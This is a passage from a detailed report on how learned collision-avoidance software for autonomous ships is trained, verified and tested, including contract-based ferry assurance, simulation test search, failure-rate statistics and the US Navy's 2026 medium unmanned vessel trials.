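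| V | How directly the other ship is heading for own vessel | Heading straight for it |

The scores run from 0 to 1, except that V falls as low as −1 when the other ship is heading directly away.

Suppose a ship is 1,000 metres away, 45 degrees to starboard, and on a crossing course that will end in a collision if neither ship turns. D is 1, T is 0.18, B is 1 and V is 0.71. If R is 0.4, the risk is 0.59. The same ship 45 degrees to port would have a B of only 0.44, and the risk would be 0.48. The program therefore receives a larger penalty for a ship on the side where it has to give way. V discourages it from crossing ahead of another ship, because the risk is higher when that ship's bow is pointing at the vessel than when the vessel passes behind and the ship is moving away. The difference can change the risk by as much as 0.4.

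The researchers subtract ten times the risk from the reward. The program also gains points for progress along the route and loses them for approaching land, for colliding and for each moment that passes. Without the reward for progress and the penalty for time, it would learn to avoid risk by never moving.

Larsen and colleagues first gave more weight to the closest point of approach, then shifted weight to the other scores until the vessel behaved as they wanted. The resulting weights therefore suit this vessel in this traffic, and a faster boat in a crowded strait might need different ones.

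Rule 17 requires a stand-on vessel to hold its course at first. It fits this scheme less well, because a program that loses points as the risk rises can limit its losses by turning early. An early turn could confuse a ship that is about to give way. Larsen and colleagues did not aim to cover Rule 17.

### Perfect scores in three encounters

The training traffic was synthetic. Each practice run had randomly placed round obstacles, which represented land, and ships that moved in straight lines. The researchers had AIS records of real traffic in the Trondheim fjord but kept them for later tests, partly because simulating the sensors against a detailed coastline would have taken too much computing. After about 4,000 practice runs, the vessel was completing its routes and almost never collided.

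They then tested it against one large ship at a time, in a head-on meeting, a crossing from starboard and a crossing from port. They ran each encounter 100 times, varying the other ship's starting angle and course by up to five degrees, and the vessel behaved correctly every time.

A hundred successes out of a hundred does not rule out occasional failures, because a vessel that fails in 3% of such encounters still has about a 5% chance of passing all 100. The result also covers only a narrow range of angles, and the researchers warned that good behaviour in isolated encounters might not carry over to more complex ones.

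The final tests used real coastlines and recorded ship tracks from three parts of the fjord: a 12-kilometre crossing, a narrow entrance with heavy two-way traffic, and an archipelago with hundreds of small islands. The vessel found its way through all three in the runs described, although it had trained only among circles and straight lines. The paper shows selected tracks but gives no collision rate. The recorded ships also followed their old tracks whatever the vessel did, so these tests cannot show how a real crew would react to a strange manoeuvre.

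### What later work has added

Waltz and Okhrin addressed one of these limits in 2022. Their network can handle any number of ships and uses data from several past moments, so late or missing AIS messages affect it less. They tested it on 18 standard encounters with several ships and a set of single-ship encounters from all directions, and it avoided collisions in all of them.

Newer research tries to improve the encounters used for training. A program that trains on random encounters spends much of its time on easy ones. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) instead search during training for encounters in which the current version of the program breaks a rule, and add them to the pool from which it practises. The other vessel must obey the rules, so that any violation is the program's fault. As the program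 improves, new failures replace the oldest ones in the pool. In simulations with two vessels on the open sea, programs trained this way obeyed the rules more consistently. The experiments covered only encounters in which the program's vessel had to give way.

Better practice still does not guarantee that the learned program will act safely. A stronger method puts a safeguard between the program and the engine and rudder. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier safeguard that calculates everywhere the vessels could be within a certain time and lets the program choose only among actions the safeguard has verified as safe. This prevents the program from making a forbidden turn, even if it has learned that the turn would be more efficient.

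The guarantee applies only if other vessels move as assumed. If their assumed top speed is 15 metres a second, the guarantee does not cover an encounter with a boat doing 20. Under that assumption, a boat could be anywhere within 150 metres of its present position after ten seconds, and anywhere within 900 metres after a minute. A safeguard that checks a minute ahead in a harbour may therefore leave the vessel no permitted action, while one that checks only ten seconds ahead may allow it into a position from which it cannot escape.

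Results also vary from one simulator to the next. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025) describes a demonstration of a newer simulator, in which a learning program steered a model of the small ferry milliAmpere. The ferry reached its goal in 57.2% of runs and collided in the other 42.8%. The vessel, sensors and task all differed from those of Larsen and colleagues, so the two results do not allow a fair comparison of the programs. Still, a perfect score shows only how one program performed in one set of encounters.

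Krasowski and colleagues point out that trials on real boats remain rare because they are expensive. Some researchers have tested learned control on the water, for instance in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control in Field Tests* (2025). Another project, *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026), concerns a vessel that collects floating waste. Such work can show whether a program copes with real water and sensors, but collecting waste doesn't test whether it can give way to other vessels or respond when they turn unexpectedly. *Sim2Sea* (2026) addresses the harder problem of moving a program from simulator to vessel in congested waters, and notes that researchers have done little systematic work near complex coastlines and ports.

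### A contract for a ferry's motion planner

Regulators and navies need a reason to trust a vessel that has been taught to avoid collisions. Developers can give them one by writing an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues (2024) outlined one for a passenger ferry in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification Principles*. Most of them worked for DNV, a company that certifies ships, and the others worked for the ferry developer Zeabuz and the university in Trondheim.

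The method, contract-based design, divides the ferry into components and gives each one a contract. The contract specifies what the component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. Every assumption must match a guarantee from another component or a person.

The ferry follows a fixed path and avoids other vessels by changing its speed. A motion planner decides where the ferry should be next, and a positioning system moves it there. To write the planner's contract, the researchers worked out how the planner could cause a collision. It could send no command, order too high or too low a speed, or order a wrong position or heading. They then traced the possible causes. Any cause that lay outside the planner became an assumption in its contract:

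| The planner assumes that | Who must guarantee it |
|---|---|
| It has a valid route and a safe minimum distance | The person or system responsible for the ferry |
| It receives the position, speed, heading, course and size of every obstacle, accurate enough | The sensing system |
| It receives the ferry's own position and motion, accurate enough | The sensing system |
| The ferry goes where the planner orders, accurately enough | The positioning system |

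In return, the planner guarantees that its next command will keep the ferry in a safe state, allowing for the errors of the other two systems.

No one can test whether something is "accurate enough" without numerical limits, which Glomsrud and colleagues leave to be agreed. For example, the minimum distance might be 50 metres, with errors of up to 10 metres in obstacle positions, 2 in the ferry's own position and 3 in its movements. The planner would then have to aim for at least 65 metres to keep the true distance at 50 or more, even if all the errors added up.

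A simulation can test the contract. In each run, another boat crosses the ferry's path at a different speed and angle, and the simulator adds errors to the reported positions, up to the agreed limits. If the true distance falls below 50 metres in one of these runs, the planner has failed to meet its guarantee. If the simulator instead shifts a boat's reported position by 25 metres, which is beyond the limits, the planner may still aim for 65 metres while the true distance falls to 35. The planner has still met its contract, because the sensing system did not meet its own. The passengers are no safer, but the engineers know that the sensing system is the component to repair.

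Glomsrud and colleagues specify the simulation evidence the planner needs but report no simulation results. For that evidence to be accepted, the scenarios must cover the situations that the contract allows, the pass mark must be measurable, and the simulated surroundings must be realistic enough. In 2024 they still regarded how to meet these conditions as a research question, so their case outlines an argument that the ferry is safe but does not yet include the central evidence.

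### From a rule to a margin

A measurable pass mark allows each run to be scored by its margin above or below that mark. If a vessel must always stay more than 50 metres from others and its closest distance is 62 metres, its margin is plus 12. If its closest distance is 45 metres, the margin is minus 5 and the vessel fails. The margin is more useful than a pass or fail result because it also shows how close a successful run came to failure.

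Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that involve time, extends this to more complicated rules. The score is the lowest margin during the run for a requirement that must always hold, and the highest margin before the deadline for one that must be met at least once by then. If a give-way vessel must turn at least 30 degrees within a minute and turns only 24, its score is minus 6. When a vessel must satisfy two requirements, its score is the lower of the two.

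Müller and colleagues express the give-way rules as time limits. Once an encounter has lasted for a set time, the vessel must make a noticeable turn before a deadline, and it must be off the collision course within twice the time allowed for the turn. The developer chooses how many seconds count as "early", and a longer limit makes the same vessel appear more compliant.

The scoring has two remaining problems. First, metres and degrees are not comparable, so a program that combines a margin of 12 metres with one of 2 degrees will treat the turn as nearer to failing, even if 12 metres at 30 knots is far more dangerous. The developers have to put both on a common scale before combining them. Second, a rule that begins "if two vessels are crossing" is satisfied whenever they are not, so a vessel could pass thousands of such tests without meeting another vessel. Müller and colleagues therefore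 use one score for how close the vessels came to having an encounter, and another for how well the vessel handled it.

### Letting the scores choose the next test

Running every possible scenario would take too long. If testers vary five variables, such as the other ship's speed and course, and try 20 values of each, they have 3.2 million combinations. At ten seconds a run, one computer would need about a year, and adding another ship would multiply the number of runs.

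*Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022) describes a way to run far fewer. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses the scenarios already tested to predict the margin in untested ones, and also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The search then favours scenarios where the predicted margin is low or the uncertainty is high. One simple way to combine the two is to subtract two standard deviations from each prediction, as in this invented example:

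| Untested scenario | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Pessimistic margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow ship crossing from port | +40 m | 5 m | +30 m |
| Fast ship crossing from starboard | +15 m | 4 m | +7 m |
| Overtaking ship that slows down | +25 m | 15 m | −5 m |

The program runs the third scenario next, even though the second has a lower predicted margin. If the result is minus 8, the program has found a failure and can stop. If the result is plus 22, the model's predictions for that scenario and similar ones become less uncertain, and the search continues until it finds a failure or the model predicts, with enough confidence, a positive margin across the whole range.

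The researchers tried this method on the collision-avoidance system of a small, fast vessel, checking whether it kept a safe distance, completed the mission and obeyed the collision regulations. They report that the method could finish the verification in a feasible time. It also found failures that would have been difficult to detect by hand or by trying every combination.

The weak point is the assumption that similar scenarios have similar margins, which often fails for collision-avoidance software. A one-degree change in another ship's heading can turn a head-on meeting into a crossing, and the software may then choose a very different manoeuvre. If failures occur only in a small part of the range between two good results, the model may give a wrong prediction with high confidence. Testers can reduce this risk by adding runs near the angles where the software changes its classification.

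In *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (2021), researchers used a neural network that picks out scenarios likely to be difficult to create 6,000 tests for a collision-avoidance program trained by reinforcement learning. The method in *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* first samples evenly across the range of possible traffic situations, then uses fixed rules to select the hazardous ones. Sampling evenly is less efficient at finding failures, but it makes it easier to see which parts of that range remain untested.

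The search itself also needs testing, and planting a known flaw is a good way to do this, because a search that misses it has little chance of finding unknown ones. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) searches for routes of two other ships that lead to a collision with a ship under test. The simplified collision-avoidance system on that ship is known to be unable to take account of all the ships when several threaten it at once.

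### How much a clean record proves

A search that finds no failures is encouraging, but testers cannot use it to estimate how often the vessel will fail at sea, because the scenarios are deliberately unusual and difficult. To estimate a failure rate, testers need scenarios that occur as often in the simulator as they do in real traffic. Even then, showing with 95% confidence that a vessel fails in fewer than one encounter in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

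Aviation has had longer to develop tests for collision avoidance. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), engineers use statistical models of how aircraft meet to estimate how often a system will fail, and separate stress tests to look for weaknesses. One kind of stress test searches for the most likely way for the system to fail, which is more useful to a designer than an implausible one. Neither method covers every scenario, so neither can guarantee that a system is safe. Testing for ships is less advanced because there is no standard model of how ships meet and respond to each other.

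Krasowski and colleagues built their sailing model to help fill this gap. It simulates ships that follow the collision regulations while they travel to their own destinations. In tests based on 4,049 critical situations, no ships collided when all of them used the model, and about 97% reached their destinations. The simulated ships can respond to a vessel under test, unlike traffic that follows straight lines or recorded tracks.

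Well-behaved traffic can make a test too easy. Several navigators in the Storfjorden experiment misjudged a ferry that unexpectedly gave way, and software may do the same. If developers use the same definition of "crossing" for the vessel and the simulated traffic, a mistake in it can go unnoticed because every ship will share it and they will all cooperate. Testers should mix in recorded tracks, ships that break the rules, and boats that stop suddenly, as one did off California.

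Sensor faults are even harder to cover because testers can simulate only the ones they have thought of. They can easily include a radar that loses a boat for two turns, but they may not think of a camera that fails when low sun reflects off wet paint. Contracts help by making each assumption explicit. An engineer can then check the planner's assumption about obstacle positions by collecting sensor data at sea and counting how often the errors exceed the agreed 10 metres. If they do so once an hour, thousands of successful simulations with smaller errors are weak evidence that the ferry will avoid collisions at sea.

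The same sea data can be used to test the simulator. Suppose engineers repeat 20 manoeuvres on the real vessel and find that the simulator overestimates the closest distance by 4 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 6 metres. A simulated distance of 62 metres could then mean 46 metres at sea (62 − 4 − 2 × 6), which is below the 50-metre limit. The 12-metre margin is therefore too small, and the engineers must either improve the simulator or require a larger margin. They also have to assume that the errors are no worse in close encounters that are too dangerous to stage with real vessels.

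Limiting the conditions of use makes all of this easier. A ferry on one short crossing meets a narrow range of boats, and its owner can stop the service in fog or strong wind. The evidence then needs to cover only the permitted conditions. But somebody has to notice when the conditions change, and the vessel needs a safe response if that happens halfway across. Handing control to an operator is a weak safeguard on its own, since the navigators in the Storfjorden experiment made at most three-quarters of their decisions correctly.

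### After an update

A software update can invalidate much of this evidence. In principle, contracts reduce the retesting needed, because a new planner that keeps the same assumptions and guarantees should fit the rest of the ferry without changes. Engineers would retest the planner but not the sensing system. This works only if the contracts include everything that matters between components. A contract that covers distances and accuracy but omits how long a message may take to arrive could miss a communication failure like the one that an anonymous source partly blamed for the California accidents. Some tests of the whole vessel are therefore necessary after every update.

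Simulated tests are easy to repeat. At 30 seconds each, 6,000 scenarios take 50 hours on one computer, or one hour if split across 50. Testers can also keep every scenario that caused a failure and rerun it on each new version of the system.

Learned programs complicate this routine. Engineers can often trace the effects of changing one rule in conventional software, but more training may alter a neural network's behaviour in any encounter, including those it used to handle well, so all the tests must be repeated. The old failures also lose their value as tests if the developers have used them for training. A program trained on one dangerous crossing a thousand times may handle it perfectly and still fail in a similar one. Developers who use the training method of Müller and colleagues therefore need a separate set of scenarios that is kept out of training, preferably found by an independent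 team using a different search method.

A safeguard makes retesting easier because it stays the same when the learned program changes. Engineers can apply their strictest checks to the safeguard, which is usually simpler, and accept that the program will sometimes choose poor manoeuvres. They still have to count how often the safeguard intervenes. If it overrules a new version ten times as often as the old one, the vessel may remain safe but become useless, or it may depend too heavily on the safeguard's assumptions about other boats.

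### What navies are known to use

Navies have published very little about how they test collision avoidance in simulation. Tham reported that Singapore's navy has used simulation to test the software of its patrol vessels, but he does not describe the scenarios or the pass marks. The clearest military connection is in Norway. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* presents a prototype test system and includes lessons from working with the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment.

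The system uses a detailed mathematical model of the ship with all its sensors and actuators, which DNV GL (now DNV) calls a digital twin. A virtual world supplies the weather, geography and other traffic. A third part generates scenarios, searches for those in which the navigation software performs badly, and scores the results for safety and compliance with the collision regulations. This approach is close to the civilian methods. The cooperation shows that a defence organisation has found those methods worth trying, but not that any navy relies on them to approve a vessel.

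A navy would have trouble adopting the ferry's contract unchanged. The ferry's sensing system may assume that boats behave in ways typical of one location, while a naval vessel may cross an ocean and meet ships that hide or falsify their AIS signals. The planner's fixed minimum distance would also fail when the vessel has to escort a ship closely or block one. A naval contract would need different distances for different orders, and somebody would have to guarantee that the vessel is using the right one. Each set of orders would then need its own scenarios and scores, and so would a change of orders when another ship is already close.

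## Sea trials of the US Navy's medium unmanned vessels in 2026

In a simulator, an engine overheats only if someone has programmed it to, so a navy eventually has to test the vessel at sea. Seven companies did sea trials in the summer of 2026 as part of a competition for US Navy orders, and in September the Navy agreed to buy 30 vessels. The evidence in this section is military, but much of it comes from companies that sell unmanned vessels, and the Navy has described its own trials only in outline.

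### Twenty-five proposals and thirty vessels

The competition replaced the Modular Attack Surface Craft programme, which the Navy closed in March 2026 after about eight months. The new programme was to cover more kinds of mission. The Navy asked for a vessel that could travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, carrying up to 25 metric tons of payload, in waves of up to about 8 feet (2.4 metres). It called the programme a marketplace because companies were to bring vessels they had largely developed at their own expense.

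Twenty-five companies applied. According to National Law Review's *Can You Protest an Other Transaction?* (2026), the Navy passed or failed each proposal on the vessel's design, the company's readiness to manufacture it and the company's plan for an on-water test. Each of the seven companies that passed was to receive $15 million for completing the trials and would then be eligible for orders. According to Fox Rothschild's *Turn The Lights Back On* (2026), the prototype work consisted of a conference and a single on-water test, and the Navy planned to go straight from testing to production.

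On 29 September, Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic Technologies each won an order for ten vessels, at an average of $40 million per vessel, with the first due before the end of September 2027. Leidos, PacMar Technologies and Sea Machines received the $15 million but no order. Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026) reports that the seventh company, Birdon, completed its testing. But The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*, which relies on USNI News, reports that Birdon did not meet the requirements. The second account fits better with Birdon's absence from the list of payments.

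Chris Miller, the programme's acting head, said the Navy had weighed autonomy together with design, production schedule and cost, so a company could win an order even if its vessel did not perform best at sea. The Navy has not published the companies' scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether a winner's vessel was better at avoiding other ships or the company could build its vessels sooner.

### The companies that never reached the water

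Two of the rejected companies, Blue Water Autonomy and Saildrone, sued the Navy in July. Saildrone said its unmanned vessels had sailed more than 2.5 million nautical miles since 2012, according to Military Times' *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy after losing out* (2026). Most of that distance presumably comes from older vessels than Spectre, the one it was offering.

The Navy had rejected Saildrone's Spectre because a summary sheet listed loaded weights above the vessel's stated maximum. On 30 October the US Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Navy had treated Saildrone unfairly, because Sea Machines had advanced with a similar problem. The Vanguard USA's *Court orders Navy to reevaluate Saildrone MUSV bid* (2026) reports that the Navy has 60 days to assess the proposal again. Until it does, it may commit no more than $1.5 billion of the programme's $2.1 billion to production. The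 September orders, at about $1.2 billion, are within that limit. The court did not decide whether Spectre is a good vessel, and no trial has yet compared it with the others.

Blue Water lost its case because it had proposed to test a catamaran but build a vessel with a single, narrow-bowed hull. The Navy found that the catamaran did not represent the vessel to be built, and the court accepted this finding as reasonable. A catamaran rolls and turns differently from a single-hulled vessel, and its radar and cameras move differently in waves, so a successful trial of one is weak evidence about the other.

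The same question applies to the companies that did go to sea, because Military Times describes the planned test as using a "surrogate vessel". A surrogate can test the autonomy software well, but it cannot show that the production vessel's engines will last or its fuel will carry it 2,500 miles. The public accounts do not say how closely each company's test vessel matched what the Navy has ordered.

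### Twenty-six hours on one command

ExecutiveGov reports that the trials tested whether each vessel could perceive its surroundings, navigate by itself under the collision regulations and complete a long mission. Miller, who gave the only published figures for the long mission, said a vessel had to run for roughly 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles with a single input from its command station.

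The test run was much shorter than the required voyage of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, which would take 100 hours. It lasted about a quarter of that time and covered about a seventh of the distance, at an average speed of about 14 knots. The Navy may have measured top speed and fuel consumption separately and calculated the range from them. That would be a reasonable way to check whether the vessel carries enough fuel, but it would not reveal faults that appear only after days of running, such as an overheating bearing.

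Running for 26 hours on one command was still a demanding test of the software, which had to follow its route and deal with any traffic it met. The difficulty depended on that traffic, but the Navy has not published the number of encounters or said whether it staged any with target boats. Even if a vessel handled all of 20 encounters correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 14%.

If a second command would have spoiled the run, the $15 million gave operators a reason to hesitate before taking control, just as a published record of autonomous miles does. Testers can avoid this by scoring justified and unnecessary takeovers separately.

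The published descriptions of the trials include no lost data links, deliberate faults or people aboard. The Navy may have tested all three, since its list of what it assessed was incomplete. But running a vessel for 26 hours without commands does not necessarily show how it behaves when the link fails. While the link works, an operator can still contact the vessel at any time. When the link drops, the software has to detect the loss and switch to a different plan, such as slowing down, continuing or heading for a meeting point. Testers have to cut the link to find faults in that plan.

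People aboard can also hide faults. If a technician restarts a frozen computer, a voyage that would have failed can be recorded as a success, and help from a nearby support boat can have much the same effect. A navy that wants to know how a vessel performs without a crew can keep people aboard for safety, but it should stop counting the run as unmanned as soon as one of them touches any equipment.

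Causing faults also takes less time than waiting for them. In a single afternoon, testers could switch off the radar, the satellite positioning and one engine in turn. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* (2026) describes a demonstration off Long Beach that lasted only three and a half hours. The two companies, which were not among the seven, said their 368-ton vessel navigated by itself and responded to system failures, but they did not say which ones.

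### The Watcher trials of December 2025

In December 2025, HII had delivered and tested two much smaller boats, fast interceptors called Watchers that it developed with the boatbuilder MetalCraft Marine for the US Marine Corps. The customer was the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office whose tests off California had ended in a collision that July.

| | Medium vessels, summer 2026 | Watcher, December 2025 |
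|---|---|---|
| Vessels | Seven companies' entries | Two boats of one design |
| Tests described in public | Perception, collision regulations, about 26 hours on one command | Company demonstrations, government-led autonomy assessments, seakeeping and performance, degraded conditions |
| Who described them | Navy officials | HII, quoting a government memorandum |
| Outcome | 30 vessels ordered | Eligible for production |

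MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* is a company statement from HII. It lists a government-led assessment and "degraded" conditions, both of which go beyond what the Navy has described for the medium vessels. Officials can choose the situations in a government-led assessment, which makes it harder for the seller to avoid a known weakness. "Degraded" conditions could mean jammed satellite positioning, a poor data link, a failed sensor or just bad weather, and HII does not specify which. HII also gives no scores and no number of runs or interventions.

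The Defense Innovation Unit concluded in a memorandum quoted by HII that the Watcher can cross hundreds of miles by itself, wait in an area and then sprint to intercept an uncooperative vessel. To intercept a vessel, the software must deliberately approach it closely, which the collision-avoidance software on a medium vessel should normally prevent, so good results in one task reveal little about performance in the other.

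Some of the Watcher's results, such as those on how its software recognises other vessels, probably also apply to HII's medium vessel, the 190-foot (58-metre) ROMULUS, because both use the company's Odyssey autonomy software. But a small interceptor like the Watcher can stop or turn within a few boat lengths, and software that has learned to rely on this will act too late in a ship.

The Pentagon moved quickly from testing to production in an earlier small-boat project. The boat passed seakeeping tests and a "single-agent" autonomy assessment, and received a memorandum of success in November 2024. The U.S. Navy approved production two months later. The autonomy assessment examined one boat acting alone, so it would not have revealed how two boats behave when one stalls in front of the other.

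### What a voyage without a failure proves

Suppose a medium vessel does complete the full 100-hour voyage and nothing fails. If failures occur at random at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of getting through T hours without one is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 / T

For 100 hours without a failure, the upper bound is 3 failures per 100 hours, or one every 33 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but the voyage alone cannot show this. If one failure occurs in the 100 hours, the bound rises to 4.7. A company that repairs the fault, starts again and reports only the second, failure-free voyage makes its vessel look more reliable than the evidence supports.

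Three companies have issued statements reporting longer tests at sea than the Navy's 26-hour run. MarineLink's *Saronic Completes Multi-Day Corsair Deployment with 24/7 Operations* (2026) reports that Saronic's 24-foot boat ran for more than 92 hours and navigated safely with communications disabled. Operators supervised it from shore and from support craft at sea. MarineLink's *MARTAC T38 USV Completes 8-Day Autonomous Mission Offshore* describes a 192-hour run by a Navy test range's 38-foot boat. It had no escort boats, and for two days it ran on one engine at a time about 400 nautical miles offshore. Marine Technology News' *Blue Water Surpasses 1000 Hours of Ocean-Based Testing* (2026) reports Blue Water's claim that it has tested its propulsion system at sea for more than 1,000 hours. Congress had required 720 hours of testing on land for the Navy's engines.

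| Run | Hours | Upper bound if nothing failed, per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Navy's long mission | 26 | 11.5 |
| Saronic's small boat | 92 | 3.3 |
| Required voyage | 100 | 3.0 |
| MARTAC's small boat | 192 | 1.6 |
| Blue Water's propulsion system | 1,000 | 0.3 |

The last column gives the companies the benefit of the doubt, because none has published a log of failures. The hours are also not directly comparable. MARTAC's boat averaged just over 4 knots, so in eight days it covered less than a third of the distance in the Navy's requirement, and its engines ran under a much lighter load. Blue Water's hours were a test of the machinery and do not show how well any software avoids ships.

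A navy that wants vessels to stay out for a month needs far lower failure rates than these trials can demonstrate. At 3 failures per 100 hours, a vessel would have about 22 failures in 30 days. Most might be minor, such as a camera that restarts itself, but a blocked fuel filter can end the mission when nobody is aboard to fix it. To show with 95% confidence that a vessel has at least a 90% chance of lasting 30 days without a failure, testers would need about 20,500 failure-free hours. Running continuously, one vessel would take more than two years to accumulate those hours, while ten identical vessels could do it in 85 days.

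The formula also assumes that the failure rate stays constant. New machinery often fails early because of mistakes in assembly, and old machinery fails because it wears out. Salt, vibration and marine growth take weeks to cause damage, so 26 hours without a failure is almost no evidence that the machinery can withstand them.

### Why hours do not simply add up

Test hours from ten vessels can be combined only if the vessels are alike. If the seven companies' long missions each lasted 26 hours, they would total 182 hours, and with no failures the formula would give an upper bound of 1.6 failures per 100 hours. But this bound applies to the average of the seven designs. If six never fail and the seventh fails every 20 hours on average, or 5 times per 100 hours, the seventh still has a 27% chance of completing 26 hours without a failure. If it does, the combined record will show no failures,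 and a buyer who applies the average bound to that design will underestimate its failure rate by more than a factor of three.

Leaving out the vessels that failed makes the error worse. If seven equally poor vessels each failed once every 26 hours on average, two or three would probably still finish the run. Counting only their hours would show no failures, even though the vessels were poor. The Navy's six successful companies did better than these hypothetical vessels, but the example shows why the total should include failed attempts.

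Software changes create a similar problem within one design. Suppose a vessel sails 80 hours, receives an update to its collision avoidance software and sails another 20, all without failure. For faults that the update may have introduced, only the last 20 hours count, and the bound is 15 per 100 hours. All 100 hours are still good evidence about the engines, unless the new software runs them differently, for example by changing speed more often. Testers therefore need separate totals of hours for the machinery, the sensors and each version of the software.

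When the first production vessels arrive in 2027, their software will probably have changed several times since the trials, and some will also have new hulls. Engineers can partly count the hours from the trials, but they have to explain what has stayed the same and check that it has.

Deployed vessels will soon produce more evidence than any trial. *US Navy unmanned surface vessel fleet to grow sevenfold in Indo-Pacific* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Captain Garrett Miller, who commands the Navy's surface development group, expects more than 30 medium vessels in the Indo-Pacific by 2030. Thirty vessels would accumulate 21,600 hours in a 30-day month at sea. Even at one failure per 1,000 hours, the fleet would have about 22 failures that month. Data on these failures would be valuable if the Navy collected it in the same way on every vessel.

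### Seahawk leaves with a carrier group

*Seahawk*, the first medium unmanned vessel to deploy with a carrier strike group, was an old prototype from outside the competition. Leidos received the contract for it in 2017. The *Theodore Roosevelt* group left San Diego with *Seahawk* on 8 October 2026, according to The Maritime Executive, though The Straits Times reports that the carrier left in late September.

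"First" needs some qualification, because in 2023 Seahawk and three other prototypes spent five months in the Pacific and visited Japan and Australia alongside a carrier group. (Stassis dates this voyage to 2024.) The main change in 2026 was in the vessels' status. *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (Fletcher, 2026) reports Captain Miller's January announcement that Seahawk and its sister Sea Hunter would no longer be experimental, and that Seahawk would become part of a strike group. He said that working with fully autonomous vessels required a "completely different mindset".

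The clearest clues to how the Navy supervises Seahawk come from its preparations. In April a Robotics Warfare Specialist operated the vessel by local remote control during training with the carrier group. The Straits Times cites a statement by Leidos that *Roosevelt* personnel operated Seahawk that summer at RIMPAC, a large exercise near Hawaii. However, Defense Daily's *Leidos MUSVs Successfully Operated With Navy At RIMPAC, Carrier Strike Group* (2026) names Sea Hunter as the only medium unmanned vessel there, so one of the reports may have confused the two vessels. Either way, sailors in the group had some practice controlling Seahawk. This suggests that at least part of the supervision takes place within the group, but does not show how many people keep watch, whether they have other duties or who takes over if the link to their ship fails.

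Refuelling is another practical problem. In September the destroyer USS *Chafee* practised an astern refuelling with Seahawk, in which the receiving vessel follows the supplier. A vessel designed to have nobody aboard still needs a way to connect the hose. According to Shephard, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, said in October that Ukraine's success with uncrewed systems would be hard to repeat across 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific. That distance is twice the range the competition required. Yet the next round of trials, which could begin as early as mid-November, requires neither high speed nor refuelling at sea. Chris Miller said he had relaxed the requirements to keep enough companies in the competition. A vessel that cannot refuel under way will have to carry more fuel, stop in port or operate closer to its base.

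The Navy's leaders already want medium vessels to do more. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, Navy Times, 29 October 2026) covers the views of the Navy's second most senior officer on their potential value to the fleet. Seahawk's voyage can help the Navy work out how to use such vessels, but it cannot show how reliable the 30 new ones will be, since they have different hulls and, in most or all cases, different software.

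### Sail with the fleet or test first

In *Prototype Warfare*, an essay for the naval affairs forum CIMSEC, Josh Richards (2026) argues that the Navy should put prototypes among its ships much earlier. The essay distinguishes evaluation, which determines whether a prototype meets a requirement, from experimentation, which determines whether experience with the prototype should change the requirement. A 2,500-mile voyage can be enough for evaluation, but experimentation requires sailors to work with the vessel repeatedly, alongside destroyers and supply ships, to learn, for example, how a commander can use it when communications are poor.

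His historical example is the aircraft carrier. In the 1920s the Navy did not know how carriers would fight, and the crew of the experimental carrier *Langley* tried new ways of handling aircraft on deck. In a 1929 exercise, *Saratoga* left the main fleet and launched a surprise strike on the Panama Canal, but was "sunk" three times. The exercise showed what an independent carrier could do and how vulnerable it was, which the Navy could not have learned from any engineering test of the ship.

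Richards also cites the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. By his account, the GAO found in January 2026 that the Navy did not always include fleet organisations when it planned operational tests, and so missed chances to use sailors' experience. In June it found that the Navy still organised its requirements, budgets and purchasing around traditional ships, five years after promising to develop unmanned systems through repeated testing and refinement. Richards wants sailors to have a formal way to change requirements, software and later production orders before the design is fixed.

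These findings support his complaint about slow learning, but not skipping independent tests. The January finding is about who takes part in planning tests, and is a reason to improve them. The carrier analogy is also weaker on safety than on tactics. Richards notes that some of *Langley*'s aviators considered its new methods dangerous, but they were aboard and could see the danger and react to it. A faulty unmanned vessel mainly endangers people on other ships, who may not know what its software is about to do. The support-boat captain thrown into the water in 2025 was taking part in a naval experiment.

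Independent testers also have less reason to overlook bad news than the seller, who wants an order, or the programme office, which wants vessels on time. This is partly why the Pentagon has a separate office for operational testing. Sailors in an exercise have other work and may remember a strange manoeuvre without recording its cause. Fleet experiments are also poor at measuring failure rates because commanders keep changing what the vessel does, as they should if they want to learn how to use it.

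A navy can combine the two, as the US Navy did in its blind trials of the Mk 18 underwater vehicles, where fleet operators ran the missions and independent testers scored them. For a medium vessel, testers could first check a short list of behaviours that protect other people: avoiding a stopped boat, responding safely when the communications link is lost, obeying an order to stop and keeping the engine off under tow. These tests would take days or weeks if the vessel passed, and testers could repeat the relevant ones after each software update. The vessel could then join the fleet, where sailors would be better able than testers to judge whether it needs a speed of 25 knots.

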